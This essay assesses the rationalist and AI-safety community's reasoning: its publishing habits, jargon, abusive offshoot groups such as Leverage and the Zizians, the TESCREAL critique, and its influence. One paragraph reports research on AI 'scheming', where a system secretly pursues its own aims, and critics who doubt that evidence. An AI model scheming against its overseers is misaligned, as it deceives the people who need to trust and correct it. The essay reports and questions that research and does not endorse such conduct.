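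Safety researchers defend their publishing habits mainly by arguing that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly, because overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews. AI researchers of all kinds now post their papers online before peer review.

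Speed isn't the only reason some safety researchers don't publish in the usual places. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that those outside universities had given him, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers who study human language with computers complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods.

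The *AI 2027* timelines model, which came out without formal peer review, provides evidence for both sides. Titotal, an outside blogger, found serious mistakes in it within about two months. Academic referees might have taken longer and checked less of the code, but they might also have found the mistakes before the *AI 2027* scenario became famous.

Private vocabulary makes outside criticism less likely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation among the features that Ahmed and colleagues identified. Rationalists use "lightcone", for example, to mean the whole future of the observable universe. Technical terms save time for people who know them, but a biologist or historian, who is less likely than a member to share the group's errors, has to learn them before joining the argument. The Alignment Forum, a more selective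 offshoot of LessWrong, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on AI alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

None of this shows how often the community is wrong. It has done at least as well as outsiders on questions about AI that have since been resolved. Closeness is a bigger problem when a question has no clear answer that would reveal a shared mistake.

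Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, may be an example. Researchers quoted in Transformer compared it with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics noted that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. They took the danger seriously and wanted stricter evidence for it.

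### The abusive groups

The charge of harm rests on a handful of small groups. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, along with others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, so Brennan had unusual access but less distance than an outside reporter would have had.

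Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, did cause harm. Its researchers worked on each other's minds in sessions that could last for hours and set off panic attacks. Some began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many gradually came to believe in the occult. In the end, rival factions fought with rituals. Former members said there was no single wrongdoer, and that people in the worst teams were both victims and perpetrators.

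Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, depended much more on its leader. He taught that people act from hidden, selfish motives. Brennan's sources described harms including violations of sexual boundaries and pressure to take drugs, but one former member thought the leader's cynical teaching did the most damage.

The most notorious group is the Zizians. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes the group as cultlike and linked to six deaths, and reports that its alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, is representing herself against federal gun charges. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reports that Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents and don't believe she acted alone. Teresa Youngblut could be sentenced to death if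 convicted of killing a Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. None of these reports describes a conviction.

Nobody knows whether abusive groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Checking this would require counting abusive groups in communities of similar size, age and living arrangements, which Brennan did not attempt. Many people in the worst groups were already vulnerable when they joined. Some were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay rent, and transgender people whose families had cut them off were especially likely to end up in such groups.

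### Which ideas contributed?

Academics who study cults often treat a group's beliefs as secondary to isolation, threats and lack of sleep, but most of Brennan's interviewees said the beliefs themselves had caused much of the trouble.

Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire "agency", the willingness to pursue a goal by unusual means or against the rules. Most people who hear a clever argument for doing something terrible don't do it, because they distrust the argument or follow convention. Someone who has trained herself out of both habits has less protection against her own mistakes.

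Brennan applies this to the Zizians, who had argued for years for a version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) in which a person should always escalate when threatened. Brennan is sure this belief led to violence, but admits that anything said about the group is speculative because it has no former members to interview. The courts have not settled what its members were thinking.

Distrust of experts can lead people to rely on other authorities instead of thinking for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of both Leverage and the Zizians, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Someone who has rejected ordinary science and finds she can't work everything out alone may look for somebody who seems to have done so.

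High stakes make extreme sacrifices seem reasonable. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, and that helping him was therefore worth any amount of their time or money. AI raises the stakes to the survival of humanity. Many people who believe in the danger don't have the skills to work on it, and some of them work endlessly on their own minds in the hope of becoming useful.

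The same beliefs did no such harm in other groups. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told himself that the future of the universe depended on whether he got out of bed and learned to program. He did learn, recovered, and now has an ordinary career and gives money to charity. Brennan found that groups did well when they had practical tasks at which they could visibly fail. Even within Leverage, the team that launched a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent ten hours at a time on psychology. Healthier people may have chosen the practical teams, so the difference only suggests that practical work helped, but it fits the evidence that judgement improves with feedback.

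Isolation made Leverage's problems worse. Its researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help in a crisis. Its teams kept their research secret from one another, so the more sensible teams could not restrain the others. Because other rationalists disapproved of Leverage, its members stopped going to parties where they had to defend it, which isolated them further.

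In Black Lotus, the leader controlled which opinions people heard. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader asked several others what they thought, then sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If he asked four people, and each had a 25% chance of taking his side, there would be a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) that at least one would, so the objector would usually hear from a supporter even though most people did not support the leader.

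So closeness can produce false beliefs as well as suffering in small, isolated groups. This is much weaker evidence of a problem with the wider community's views on AI, which anyone can read and criticize. Brennan recommends that members keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the movement, and distrust any long, abstract argument for hurting someone.

### The TESCREAL critique

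Some critics object to the community's values more than to its habits. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, extropians and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

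In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the ideals behind the race to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think racism, ableism and other attitudes of that movement remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid responsibility. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety procedures for such systems.

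Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, but denies that they share an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume voters should choose their leaders. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven. Globaia is more careful in its summary of the paper, noting that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts every view the paper describes.

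Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever her moral philosophy. This is true if she thinks the risk is large, but if she thinks it is tiny, her priorities depend heavily on how much she cares about people who don't exist yet. The longtermist part of the critique therefore still matters.

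An idea's origins are poor evidence about whether it is true. Eugenicists' interest in improving human beings is no evidence about when AI will surpass human researchers. The claim about present attitudes is easier to check. Thorstad has listed controversial speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, for every year from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 the organisers responded to protests by changing one invited speaker's talk to a book signing, but they invited him back the next year as a special guest. The speaker lists show what the organisers will tolerate, but they are weaker evidence of what most rationalists think.

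Gebru and Torres's critique is most relevant to accuracy where it concerns the assumptions that Brennan concedes. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will transform the world, though they disagree about nearly everything else. If they took that assumption from the same tradition, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

### Does the community correct itself?

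The community is unusually willing to publish claims that could embarrass it. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in public and paid titotal for finding errors. Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes and Brennan's investigation also came from within the same circles. *Against EA community received wisdom*, posted on the effective altruists' forum, describes a "rot" in the community and advises readers to put little trust in its leaders, that forum or LessWrong.

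Corrections to the AI 2027 model changed a published date within months, but the community's publishing habits have changed more slowly. Thorstad criticised the lack of peer review in 2023, and three years later *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) was still arguing for peer review. A group of researchers is now preparing an AI alignment journal with fast, paid reviews, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*. Reviewers will sign their reviews, which rewards good reviewing but may discourage harsh verdicts, since an author could be a future employer.

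Insiders also vouch for their leaders. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* is by someone who used to wonder whether anyone had properly checked the movement's main ideas, and who became steadily more impressed after meeting senior figures and joining Forethought, a research organisation. First-hand knowledge is some evidence, but someone who works with these people and shares many of their beliefs is likely to find their reasoning convincing whether or not it is correct.

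### Correctness or influence?

Outsiders offer their strongest evidence when they change their minds. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Ahmed and colleagues describe politicians on both sides of the Atlantic turning to the community for solutions.

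How strongly this supports the community's views depends on why people changed their minds. Suppose an outsider gives the views a 20% chance of being right, and thinks laboratories and governments would be 80% likely to adopt them if they were right and 20% likely if they were wrong. Seeing them adopted should raise her estimate to 50%. But if the influence of donors and well-placed members meant the views had a 60% chance of being adopted even if they were wrong, her estimate should rise only to 25%.

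Money clearly helped these ideas spread. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of the organisations and writers promoting them. The fund closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year, but the ideas kept spreading, so they did not depend on him alone. The laboratories are not independent judges of these ideas either. Many prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing drew them into the field, and Transformer argues that companies use warnings of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible builders of a dangerous technology.

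Agreement from people with fewer ties to the community is better evidence that its beliefs are right. Superforecasters have raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who rejected the community's extinction estimates as a basis for policy, now call AI transformative. Both changes support the community's early belief that AI would become very powerful, though the models' test results support it more directly. Neither the superforecasters nor Narayanan and Kapoor have endorsed the community's higher estimates of extinction risk. Those estimates have spread through organisations that community members helped to found or fund, so their spread is mostly evidence of the community's influence.
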